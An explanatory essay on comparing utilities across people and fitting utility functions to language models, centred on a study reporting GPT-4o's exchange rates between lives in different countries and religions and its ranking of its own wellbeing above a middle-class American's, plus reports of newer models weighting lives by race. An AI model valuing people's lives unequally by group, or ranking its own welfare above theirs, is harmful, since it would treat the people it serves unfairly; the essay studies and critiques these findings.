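# Comparing utilities across people and cultures, and whose values an AI system's utilities represent

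## What utilities measure and why comparing people's is hard

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists have long used utility functions to describe what people want, and AI researchers now fit them to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a researcher asks one of these models in English whether it would prefer that a clinic open in a poor rural district or that a university open in the capital, and the model picks the clinic. When the researcher asks the same question in Arabic, the model picks the university.

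Several explanations would fit. The translator may have unintentionally changed the question. The model may be close to indifferent and answer more or less at random, in which case asking again in English could also have changed the answer. Or it may quite reliably favour clinics in English and universities in Arabic, perhaps because it learned each language from people who differ on the matter. Only this last explanation gives much reason to say that the two answers express somebody's values, and even then it is not obvious whether those values belong to the model, to English and Arabic writers, or to the company that trained it. One pair of outcomes cannot settle this. Researchers need many pairs, a way of turning choices into numbers, and a clear idea of what the numbers mean. Economists worked out most of what such numbers mean decades ago, in debates about people's utilities.

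### Rankings, gambles and arbitrary units

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a study that fits utilities to language models, calls preferences that meet both conditions coherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates transitivity. No numbers can represent these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea.

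If a person's preferences are coherent, many different sets of numbers can represent them. For example, 3, 2 and 1 can represent a ranking of three outcomes, and so can 1,000, 2 and 1. Numbers used this way are ordinal utilities, which represent only the ranking. Cardinal utilities also represent the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, so it is meaningful to say that the gap between the first and second is twice the gap between the second and third.

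The usual way to measure how far apart a person's utilities are, and not just their order, is to ask about gambles. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than how they rank the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered it and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. For example, suppose a person likes oranges best, apples least, and bananas in between. We offer them a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that yields an orange with probability p and an apple otherwise, and we adjust p until they are indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, the banana's utility is 60 per cent of the way from the apple's to the orange's.

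The procedure needs orderly preferences over gambles as well as over fruit, and List (2002) sets out the conditions in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*. The person must rank all gambles completely and transitively. No outcome may be so good or so terrible that any chance of it, however small, settles the choice. And if the person prefers x to y, they must still prefer the gamble with x when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. If these conditions hold, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function in which a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

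More than one such function fits the person's choices. If the orange gets 10 and the apple gets 0, the banana must get 6, but the person's choices don't require the first two numbers to be 10 and 0.

| | u | 3u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Banana | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| Apple | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble: 60% orange, 40% apple | 6 | 23 | 60 |

Under both u and 3u + 5, the gamble has the same expected utility as the banana, which matches the person's indifference between them. Squaring u keeps the fruits in order but puts the gamble well above the banana, so u² is a valid ordinal utility function for this person but not a valid cardinal one. The person's choices give no reason to prefer u or 3u + 5. In both, the step from banana to orange is two-thirds of the step from apple to banana (4 against 6, or 12 against 18). Whether an apple is worth 0 or 5, and an orange 10 or 35,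 is an arbitrary choice of scale. We can multiply u by any positive number and add any constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree.

The 60 per cent figure comes from a choice about risk, and a person may decline a gamble because they dislike risk, not because they like bananas. So von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure how strongly people want things, even when those utilities perfectly predict choices among gambles.

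### From one person to two

The arbitrary zero and unit do no harm when only one person is involved, but they cause trouble when there are two. Suppose the first person is Anna, and the second, Ben, has utilities v and nearly the opposite tastes. They must choose one kind of fruit, and someone proposes adding their utilities and picking the fruit with the highest total.

| | Anna: u | Ben: v | u + v | (3u + 5) + v | u + (3v + 5) |
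|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 | 0 | 10 | **35** | 15 |
| Banana | 6 | 5 | **11** | 28 | 26 |
| Apple | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 | **32** |

The banana has the highest total with the original numbers, but the orange does if we rescale Anna's utilities, and the apple does if we rescale Ben's. Neither rescaling changes either person's preferences among the fruits or among gambles. Only the multiplier affects which fruit has the highest total, because adding 5 raises every total equally. The constant would also matter if we were asking whether Anna or Ben is worse off.

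An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's gain or level of utility is greater than, less than or equal to another's. List distinguishes comparisons of levels (is Ben with an apple better off than Anna with a banana?), comparisons of units (does Ben gain more from a switch than Anna loses?) and comparisons with a shared zero, such as a line between pleasure and pain. None of these comparisons is meaningful if each person's numbers can be rescaled separately. Asking Anna and Ben about more gambles does not help, because their answers would still allow separate rescaling.

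The economist Lionel Robbins had made this point against his fellow economists before von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) examines a popular argument for redistribution. Its premise is that the more income people have, the less they value an extra pound. From this it is inferred that a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does, and so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about each person separately, but he held that nothing in economics justifies comparing the rich man's valuation with the poor man's.

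Robbins argued that no test can settle comparisons of satisfaction between people. If two observers disagree over whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A, or offer A both and watch which one A chooses. If they disagree over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would measure only their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. In Robbins's view, we could call this claim hateful and point to the strife it causes, but we could not show that it is false, or that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction.

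Robbins's objection was narrower than later readers sometimes took it to be. He was content for governments to assume equal capacity as a convention, and firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. He objected to presenting the convention as a scientific finding. In a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of their differences as very slender. Even Mises Wire, the blog of an institute whose school of economics rejects interpersonal comparisons as unscientific, interprets the 1938 reply as stopping short of calling them meaningless.

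One objection is that people make these comparisons every day and seem to manage. For example, a cook drops Marmite paté from the menu because one guest finds it revolting and the other, who loves it, will only mildly miss it. Robbins replied that people in different times and places make quite different assumptions about who feels how much, as we would expect if the comparisons rest on convention.

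Kenneth Arrow, whose early work on collective choice also ruled out interpersonal comparisons, later tried to give the everyday practice of making them a firmer meaning under the name "extended sympathy". Arrow (2014), in *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the Spanish translation of a 1978 article, treats judgements of the form "person i in state x is better off than person j in state y" as hypothetical choices between being i in x and being j in y. Nobody can carry out such a choice, but Arrow argued that this is no objection in itself. A sick person prefers to be well whether or not a cure exists, and a cure would only make the preference testable. He also proposed counting everything that affects satisfaction as a kind of good, including both wine and the capacity to enjoy it. With a complete list of such goods, everybody has the same utility function over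 the list, and people differ only in which goods they have.

Arrow himself raised two doubts. The construction needs every judge to give the same answer, but if another person's satisfaction depends on an inner quality the judge has never had, the judge is guessing, and two judges may guess differently. He was also uneasy about treating a person as a list of qualities because it seemed to deny something about individuality, though he was not sure how to state or defend the point. He said this feeling had made him slow to give up purely ordinal utilities.

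The disagreement among judges looks like the more damaging of these. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2017) find that combining people's differing extended preferences raises a problem related to the one Arrow found for ordinary preferences. His impossibility theorem shows that no procedure using only individual rankings can produce a collective ranking for every possible set of preferences while also following unanimous preferences, judging each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and letting no one dictate the result. Extended preferences were supposed to supply the comparisons that would get around such limits. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition about judging each pair separately.

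Even if everyone agreed on the rankings, extended sympathy would yield only comparisons of levels. We could use these to find the worst-off person and favour the state in which that person does best. Adding utilities also requires knowing the size of the differences, and ranking "Anna with a banana" above "Ben with an apple" doesn't show how much better off Anna is.

List instead compares the problem to translation, an analogy that suits the case of a model questioned in two languages rather well. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either reading will fit everything the speaker ever says if the linguist adjusts the translations of enough other words. Linguists can still translate because they settle on the simpler scheme. List thinks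 utilities are in the same position. The evidence cannot rule out a person whose every pleasure and pain is a thousand times stronger than everyone else's. This doesn't make comparison impossible, but it does mean that something besides evidence has to fix the scale.

He describes two ways to fix it. One is to stipulate that certain states count equally for everybody, for instance that moving from deprivation to having all one needs is the same gain for each person. This is a form of normalisation, a rule that sets the zero and unit of each utility function so that they can be compared or added, and its justification is openly moral. The other is to assume that some observable sign, such as facial expression or brain activity, tracks utility in the same way in everyone. The economist John Harsanyi, known for his proposal to add up everyone's utilities, defended that assumption as ordinary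 scientific method, arguing that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, there is no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. List's account seems the most useful one here, partly because he accepts Robbins's main claim. On this account, anyone who adds utilities across people should state which rule fixed the scale.

### Fitting utilities to a language model

A forced choice offers two outcomes and requires the respondent to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues give a model two short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", ask which it would prefer, and instruct it to reply with only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models with 500 outcomes. Because these make 124,750 possible pairs, they didn't ask about every pair but used a procedure to select those likely to be most informative.

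A model may answer the same question differently each time, and may favour whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. A model that always replied "A" would score 50 per cent on every pair and appear indifferent. Since the format doesn't let a model express indifference or decline to answer, completeness has to be inferred from how far the proportions are from an even split. Larger models gave more decisive answers on this measure. Transitivity is easier to check. The team sampled triples of outcomes and estimated the chance that a model's preferences among them were circular, which fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. This is fairly good evidence that a utility function can summarise the choices, but it leaves open whether the choices reflect anything like the satisfactions that Robbins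 and Arrow had in mind.

To turn proportions into utilities the team fitted a Thurstonian model. It supposes that an outcome has no single fixed utility but a bell-shaped spread of them, with mean μ and variance σ². Each time the question comes up, one value is drawn for x and another, independently, for y, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

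where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Say the clinic has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8, and the university has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6. The difference in means is 1. The variances are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1, so the denominator is 1 as well. Φ(1) is about 0.84, and the formula predicts that the model picks the clinic 84 times in 100. Fitting runs this backwards: a computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed proportions.

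Applying 3u + 5 again changes the means to 11 and 8 and triples the standard deviations to 2.4 and 1.8. The difference between the means is now 3, the variances add up to 9, and the denominator is 3, so the prediction is still 84 per cent. Because both sets of numbers predict the same choices, whoever fits the model has to impose a zero and a unit, for instance by requiring the means to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Like Anna's and Ben's utilities, those elicited from two language models, or from one model questioned in English and in Arabic, may be on different scales, so a clinic that scores 2 in one language and 11 in the other may be equally attractive in both.

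The noise in a model's choices could serve as a common unit, but only if a unit of noise represents the same difference in value in each language. The formula depends only on the gap between two outcomes relative to the noise, and we can estimate that ratio from how consistently the model chooses. Suppose the gap between clinic and university is 0.6 noise units in Arabic and 1.8 in English. The model then picks the clinic about 73 per cent of the time in Arabic and 96 per cent in English. This is a real difference in behaviour, but it may not mean that the model values clinics more in English. If the model reads Arabic less reliably, it will make more mistakes in Arabic, and every gap measured in noise units will shrink even if its values are the same. List describes the same assumption for people, that an observable sign tracks utility identically in everyone. The assumption may be reasonable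 in a given case, but anyone who relies on it has to argue for it.

The noise also makes these cardinal utilities different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which come from choices between gambles. The two need not agree, and Mazeika and colleagues ask separately whether a model values a gamble at the average of its prizes.

Much can still be compared without a common unit, including rankings, how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and the ratio between two utility gaps within each function. Exchange rates, the number of units of one good that a function treats as equal to one unit of another, can also be compared. Rescaling doesn't change them, because they depend only on which outcomes the function values equally.

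### One function, whose, and whose it should be

With this in hand, the clinic and the university raise three questions that are easy to run together.

Researchers can test whether a model has a single utility function using only the model's own choices. They can fit utilities to its answers in English and measure how well those utilities predict its answers in Arabic. They can run the same test across deployment contexts, meaning the tasks a model is performing when it makes a choice, such as writing a news article. The test doesn't need a common unit of utility because it compares predicted choices with actual ones.

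We can tell whose utilities a model's resemble only by comparing its choices with the preferences of a reference population, the group its utilities are supposed to represent. That population must be specified carefully. "Arabic speakers" covers people in more than twenty countries, and those who write a great deal online may not be typical of the rest. Once the group's preferences are known, its rankings can be compared directly with the model's, but comparing the strength of their preferences requires normalisation, which puts the two sets of utilities on a common scale. Whether the model has a single utility function is a separate question. It could have one stable set of utilities that resembles nobody's, or two sets that each match the speakers of one language quite closely.

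Whose utilities a model ought to have is a moral and political question that forced-choice data can't answer. Robbins argued similarly that even if economists could measure and sum people's satisfactions, they would need a further argument to show that anyone ought to increase the sum. Even if a model's answers in Arabic matched a perfect survey of Arabic speakers, someone would still have to decide whether it should follow the majority of them, give minorities more weight, or give the same answer to everyone in every language. One option is Harsanyi's proposal to add up everyone's utilities, but somebody has to decide how large a unit each person gets before the sum can be used to choose between the clinic and the university.

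## GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, seems to treat saving one person in Japan as equal to saving about ten people in the United States. The model never stated this exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues inferred it from a large number of forced choices, in the same study that fitted utilities to 23 models. They fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices, drew a curve through the utilities for each country, and calculated how many rescues in one country would match a single rescue in another. Most critics object to their description of the rates as "deeply ingrained biases", which goes beyond what they calculated.

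### The evidence for a single utility function

In the main experiment, the team fitted the utilities to answers on 8,965 pairs of outcomes, with ten answers for each order of the two outcomes. They then checked, on other randomly chosen pairs, whether the model usually picked the outcome with the higher mean utility. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a simulated respondent that answers by tossing a coin.

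| | GPT-4o | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers going to the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Correct predictions on other pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The coin scores above 50 per cent in the first row because 20 tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues give the probability of a cycle as a logarithm, which the last row converts assuming the base is 10, as in their plot. If that assumption is right, GPT-4o produces cycles more often than the largest models in the study, which did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but far less often than chance would.

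The fitted utilities were also more accurate for more capable models. Their accuracy had a correlation of about 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. More capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

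The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict an outcome's fitted utility when the model reads that outcome alone. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance, but in one with 70 billion, it did nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Larger models therefore seem to represent something like the goodness of an outcome even without an alternative to compare it with. The probe would succeed whether this is a preference or a general sense of how good a piece of news sounds.

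These results make it hard to argue that the answers are just noise, but they are weaker evidence about close comparisons. The outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, so many random pairs are easy to rank, and a respondent with only a rough sense of good and bad would rank them consistently. Saving people in Japan and saving people in the United States are much more alike. These outcomes come from a different set of questions, and the 92 per cent figure doesn't show how well the fitted utilities separate them.

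### From utilities to an exchange rate

In the exchange-rate experiments, each outcome specifies a good and a quantity, such as ten lives saved in the United States. After fitting utilities in the usual way, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of people saved and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln 1 is 0, b_X is the utility of saving one person from country X. The slope a_X determines how fast utility rises with N. Every tenfold increase in N adds the same utility, so going from 1 person to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. This curve often fitted the utilities very closely, and the team dropped cases where it did not.

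To find an exchange rate, we set two curves equal and solve for one of the quantities:

a_US ln N_US + b_US = a_JP ln N_JP + b_JP

N_US = exp( (a_JP ln N_JP + b_JP − b_US) / a_US )

Suppose both slopes are 0.5, and saving one person has utility 1 in Japan and −0.15 in the United States. (These numbers are invented to reproduce the headline rate.) Dividing the gap of 1.15 by the slope gives 2.3, and exp(2.3) is about 10. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this or any other exchange rate.

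The rate does depend on two quite different features of the model's choices, as we can see by varying the example.

| Gap between countries | Slope | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.575 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 0.25 | 99 |

A large rate can result from a large utility gap between countries or from a weak response to the number of people. In the last row the gap is the same as in the first, but the model is half as responsive to numbers, and the rate rises from 10 to 99. The exponential also magnifies errors. Overestimating the gap by 0.2 inflates the rate by about half when the slope is 0.5, and more than doubles it when the slope is 0.25. We should probably trust the order of the countries more than any particular ratio.

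The exchange rate is the same at every quantity only if the two slopes are equal. If the American slope in the example were 0.6, one Japanese life would equal about 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal only about 316. Mazeika and colleagues say they combine "forward and backward comparisons" to get a single figure, but don't give a formula for this step.

With logarithmic utility and equal slopes, going from 10 people saved to 20 adds the same utility in Japan as in the United States, because b cancels out of the difference. The function ranks saving Japanese people above saving the same number of Americans, but it doesn't always make an additional Japanese life worth ten additional American ones. "One Japanese life is worth ten American lives" reasonably summarizes where the curves reach equal utility, but not how much each additional life adds.

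### What the rate describes

Of the eleven countries in the experiment, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most, followed in order by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is very nearly the order from poorest to richest by income per person, which may help explain the ranking. A model could have learned from writing about global poverty that help does more good in poor countries, or it could have absorbed a more general sympathy for people it reads about as disadvantaged, and the exchange rates are compatible with both explanations.

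Mazeika and colleagues found similar gaps in other comparisons. GPT-4o treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. In a comparison of years of healthy life for named individuals, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A diagram in the paper equates one American life with five Norwegian lives, but only to illustrate what an exchange rate is. Norway was not among the eleven countries in the results.

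All the numbers behind these rates come from GPT-4o's utility function, so the rates don't compare the utilities of the people concerned. Adding Anna's utilities to Ben's required a common unit because the numbers came from two functions. Here, nobody consulted the patients in Japan or the United States. Similarly, a donor who gives to one hospital and not another has weighed two groups of patients, perhaps unfairly, without measuring how much any of them wants to live. The exchange rate doesn't imply that a Japanese patient gains ten times as much from a cure as an American one, or that GPT-4o would say so. Robbins's objection to comparing satisfactions therefore doesn't apply to the rate, though it would apply to anyone who used the rate to argue that saving Japanese patients produces more satisfaction.

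We also can't tell from the rate whose values GPT-4o has picked up, because the experiment had no human respondents. It would be surprising if a representative sample of Americans put American lives last. Two other findings from the study bear on the question indirectly. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across companies, which the team suspects is due to overlapping training data. Most models also clustered tightly together on 150 proposals for United States policy. But the team judged the cluster's political position by comparing it with politicians simulated by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. A resemblance to a simulated politician would be weak evidence of a resemblance to the real one, and still weaker evidence about any population.

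### Preferring news and choosing whom to save

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. However, their prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The prompt doesn't offer a trade or make the model responsible for either outcome, and both observations could be true at once.

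Someone can prefer one piece of news to another without caring more about the people in it, because the event reported may imply other things. Suppose we hear that doctors have saved 1,000 people from cholera in Japan. Cholera is very rare there, so the report implies a serious outbreak and may be bad news on balance. The same report from a country where cholera is common would be good news. A doctor might reasonably prefer to hear the second report, but still treat patients in both countries as equally important if both had outbreaks and there was only one shipment of medicine.

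In their discussion of limitations, Mazeika and colleagues accept part of this. An outcome has a utility only relative to some starting point, and the prompt doesn't specify one, so each model uses its own. For example, a model whose starting point already includes a cure for cancer would assign little utility to hearing about one. They say this complicates comparisons between models but caused little distortion in practice. It also complicates comparisons between countries within one model, since the model may use a different starting point for each country.

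The questions about lives specify terminal illness, which exists everywhere, so the distortion should be milder than in the cholera example. But a model's answers might still reflect an assumption that a very ill American would probably have received good treatment anyway, which would make news of the rescue add less utility. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, said in an online exchange with critics that the team had tried adding the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out differences in healthcare, and that the sizes of the utilities were quite robust to the change.

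One of the critics reran the released code on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with a more explicit template, in which each option states that one group survives and the other dies. The gaps between nationalities and between religions shrank considerably but didn't disappear. Mazeika replied that the explicit wording describes different states of the world, so we shouldn't expect the same utilities. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function that holds under every wording.

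This seems a fair defence of the fitting procedure, but accepting it removes most of the reason for alarm about the rate. People worry about the ten-to-one figure because they imagine a model allocating medicine or advising a government, where saving one group does mean not saving the other. The explicit template is closer to that choice than the original prompt. The critic's rerun is informal and nobody has reviewed it, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Still, anyone who cites the ten-to-one rate as a fact about how GPT-4o would allocate help has to explain why the rate should hold when the prompt is reworded to make the allocation explicit.

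To check the effect of wording, Mazeika and colleagues varied the question's phrasing, the option labels, the punctuation and the language, and in one test put long software-engineering logs before the question. The resulting utilities correlated strongly across versions for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But the rephrased questions were close synonyms, such as "Which of these choices would you select?", and they left the ambiguity about news in place.

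An exchange rate can also change a lot while the correlation stays strong. In the earlier example, halving the gap between Japan and the United States reduces the rate from 10 to 3.2. A change of that size in two or three outcomes will barely affect a correlation computed over a list that runs from small gifts to global catastrophes. So the paper's checks and the critic's rerun may both be right, if the broad ordering of outcomes is stable but the ratios between similar outcomes are not.

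### Position bias and the missing neutral answer

When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" regardless of their order, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Some critics took this position bias as a sign that the choices reflect the question's format more than any values.

Mazeika and colleagues think that a model picks the same letter in both orders when it is indifferent between the options and the format doesn't allow that answer. In their main example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. Across many models, utilities predicted choices better when they were fitted to answers averaged over the two orders.

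The illustration is good evidence that position bias doesn't outweigh GPT-4o's stronger preferences. It's less clear that "always A" means indifference. A model with a fixed bias towards the first option would also choose A in both orders when two outcomes are close in utility, and choose the outcome it prefers when they are far apart. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too, by cancelling the bias.

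The two explanations differ over mild preferences. Suppose a model prefers the Japanese rescue by half a noise unit, so that without any position bias it would choose it 69 per cent of the time. If the model also has a bias towards "A" worth two noise units, it picks the Japanese rescue more than 99 per cent of the time when it comes first and about 7 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 53 per cent, so a real but mild preference looks almost like a tie. This could shrink both the gaps between countries and the differences between saving more and fewer people. Because the exchange rate divides one by the other, it could move in either direction.

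Averaging over orders deals with position, but it doesn't give the model a way to decline the comparison. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o with and without that option. They asked it to rate its preference between every pair of the same eleven countries, three times in each order. One version used a four-point scale that forced the model to lean towards one country, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries got the same score.

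The result confirms, with a clearer test, what Mazeika and colleagues had mentioned in passing, that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's population if someone asks it outright. They took the exchange rates to reveal values that the denial conceals. Khan and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the model's answers depend largely on how the researcher asks and that the hierarchy of countries may come from the evaluation rather than the model.

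Both conclusions seem too strong. If GPT-4o were simply indifferent between nationalities, a forced choice shouldn't produce a ranking, because the model could split its answers evenly or always say "A", as Mazeika and colleagues' own account of position bias implies. The missing neutral option can't be the whole explanation, and something in the model must skew its answers when it has to pick. But a skew that appears only when the model is forced to choose is weak evidence that it secretly values some people more. A doctor who sincerely regards all her patients as equal might also show a pattern if she had to name a favourite a thousand times.

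The neutral answers also have a weakness as evidence, because developers train chatbots to give inoffensive replies to questions about the worth of different groups, and "No preference" is the obvious one. That reply may predict the model's conduct no better than a company's equal-opportunities statement predicts its hiring. Khan and colleagues showed that the ranking vanishes when GPT-4o may decline to rank, but they averaged ratings and didn't calculate how many lives in one country it would treat as equal to one in another. Their results are therefore not on the same scale as the exchange rates.

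The model's decisions would be more informative than its answers to either kind of question. A researcher could give the model medical case files, ask it to assign a limited number of beds, and vary only the patients' nationality. If GPT-4o gave beds to Japanese patients ahead of equally ill Americans, the exchange rate would have predicted a decision that matters. Asking which painting the model would save from a fire is less informative, because that is another hypothetical question and the model would probably recognise it as one.

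### Answers after reasoning, and newer models

In the original experiment GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't work through the question before answering. Mazeika wrote in the online exchange that when models reason first, the exchange rates come much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of answers to a person's snap judgements and considered ones, and said the team would soon add the result to the paper. The result does not appear in the version published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Without figures, "much closer to 1" could mean anything from a rate of 3 to near equality.

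An independent experiment gives some reason to expect reasoning to matter. Khan and colleagues had five leading models compare job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models either gave only a rating or had to explain themselves first. Explaining first shifted the ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. The experiment concerned cover letters, not lives, and a shift needn't be towards equal treatment, but it shows that models can express different preferences when they explain themselves before answering.

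If Mazeika's description is right, the exchange rate that matters depends on how people use the model. An assistant that writes out its reasoning before recommending how to spend an aid budget might show almost no difference between countries. A system that outputs only a number for each of thousands of applications might behave more like GPT-4o in the original experiment. We would then have to specify the amount of reasoning, as well as the model, when asking for an exchange rate.

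In late 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to newer models, comparing people by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Most of the models showed large gaps. For GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o, lives in most racial groups counted about equally, but a white person's life counted for about a twentieth of anyone else's. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a white person's life counted for about an eighth of a black person's and an eighteenth of a South Asian person's. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave results much like GPT-5's on race. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, weighted lives roughly equally across race and sex. The blogger suspected that xAI had arranged this deliberately, but offered no direct evidence.

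These results suggest that GPT-4o's pattern extends to other models, including some from developers outside the US. But the rerun used the same method, so the objections to the original experiment still apply. The logarithmic curve still turns modest gaps in utility into large ratios, and the rates still come from stated preferences rather than decisions with consequences. The rerun also hasn't been peer reviewed, so its precise ratios deserve even more caution than those for GPT-4o.

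One of the blogger's findings gives a reason to doubt that the exchange rates measure how models value people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two labels refer to largely the same people. American writers who use the first phrase tend to be more sympathetic than those who use the second, and the model probably learned these attitudes along with the words. A utility function over people would give both labels much the same value, so the function fitted to Haiku's choices seems to be at least partly over descriptions. The same may be true of the exchange rates between countries, which also come from choices between descriptions, such as "a person from Japan" and "a person from the United States".

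## The same utility questions in seven languages and five writing tasks

Translation replaces every word in a question, so it should show whether a model's choices depend partly on how an outcome is described. As one of their checks on wording, Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions and outcomes in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, trying to keep the meaning constant and the phrasing natural. They fitted a set of utilities in each language, compared every pair of languages, and concluded from the strong correlations that the preferences are robust across languages.

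This is good evidence against GPT-4o having unrelated values in each of its languages, but much weaker evidence that it would value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones when asked in Arabic as well as in English.

### What a correlation leaves out

The statistic they used, the Pearson correlation, compares each outcome's distance from the average utility in one language with its distance from the average in the other:

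r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the utilities of outcome i in the two languages, and ū and v̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 when one set of utilities is a rescaled copy of the other, as with u and 3u + 5, and close to 0 when the two sets are unrelated.

The zero and unit of fitted utilities are arbitrary, so it makes sense to compare languages using correlation, which ignores both. But correlation also ignores how decisive the model is. If every utility gap were half as many noise units in Arabic as in English, a pair that GPT-4o decides 98 to 2 in English would be split 84 to 16 in Arabic, and the correlation would still be 1.

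A small change in utilities can also change an exchange rate a lot while barely affecting the correlation between languages. Suppose utilities run from about −3 to 3, and the slope a is 0.2 for both Japan and the United States. Saving ten people instead of one then adds 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, to the utility. If saving one person in Japan has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one in the United States, saving ten people in the United States has the same utility as saving one in Japan. If the gap is 0.32 when the questions are asked in Arabic, the exchange rate is exp(0.32 / 0.2), or about 5, so a shift of 0.14 has halved it. If that were the only change in a list of 500 outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two languages would fall from 1 to about 0.99998.

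Translation probably affects the utility of more than one outcome. The next table assumes that it shifts every utility at random, and that all outcomes about one country shift together, which moves the country's whole curve up or down. The slope is still 0.2.

| Correlation between two languages | Typical shift in an outcome's utility | Typical change in an exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.7 times |
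| 0.95 | 0.33 | 10 times |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 31 times |

In the first row, the gap between two countries contains two shifts of 0.14, which combine to about 0.20. Dividing by the slope gives 1, and exp(1) is about 2.7. The real changes may well be smaller. For example, a clumsy Arabic phrase for "terminal illness" would lower the utility of rescues in every country without changing the exchange rates. Still, most people would call all three correlations strong, yet they are compatible with anything from a modest change in the rates to a complete reordering of the countries.

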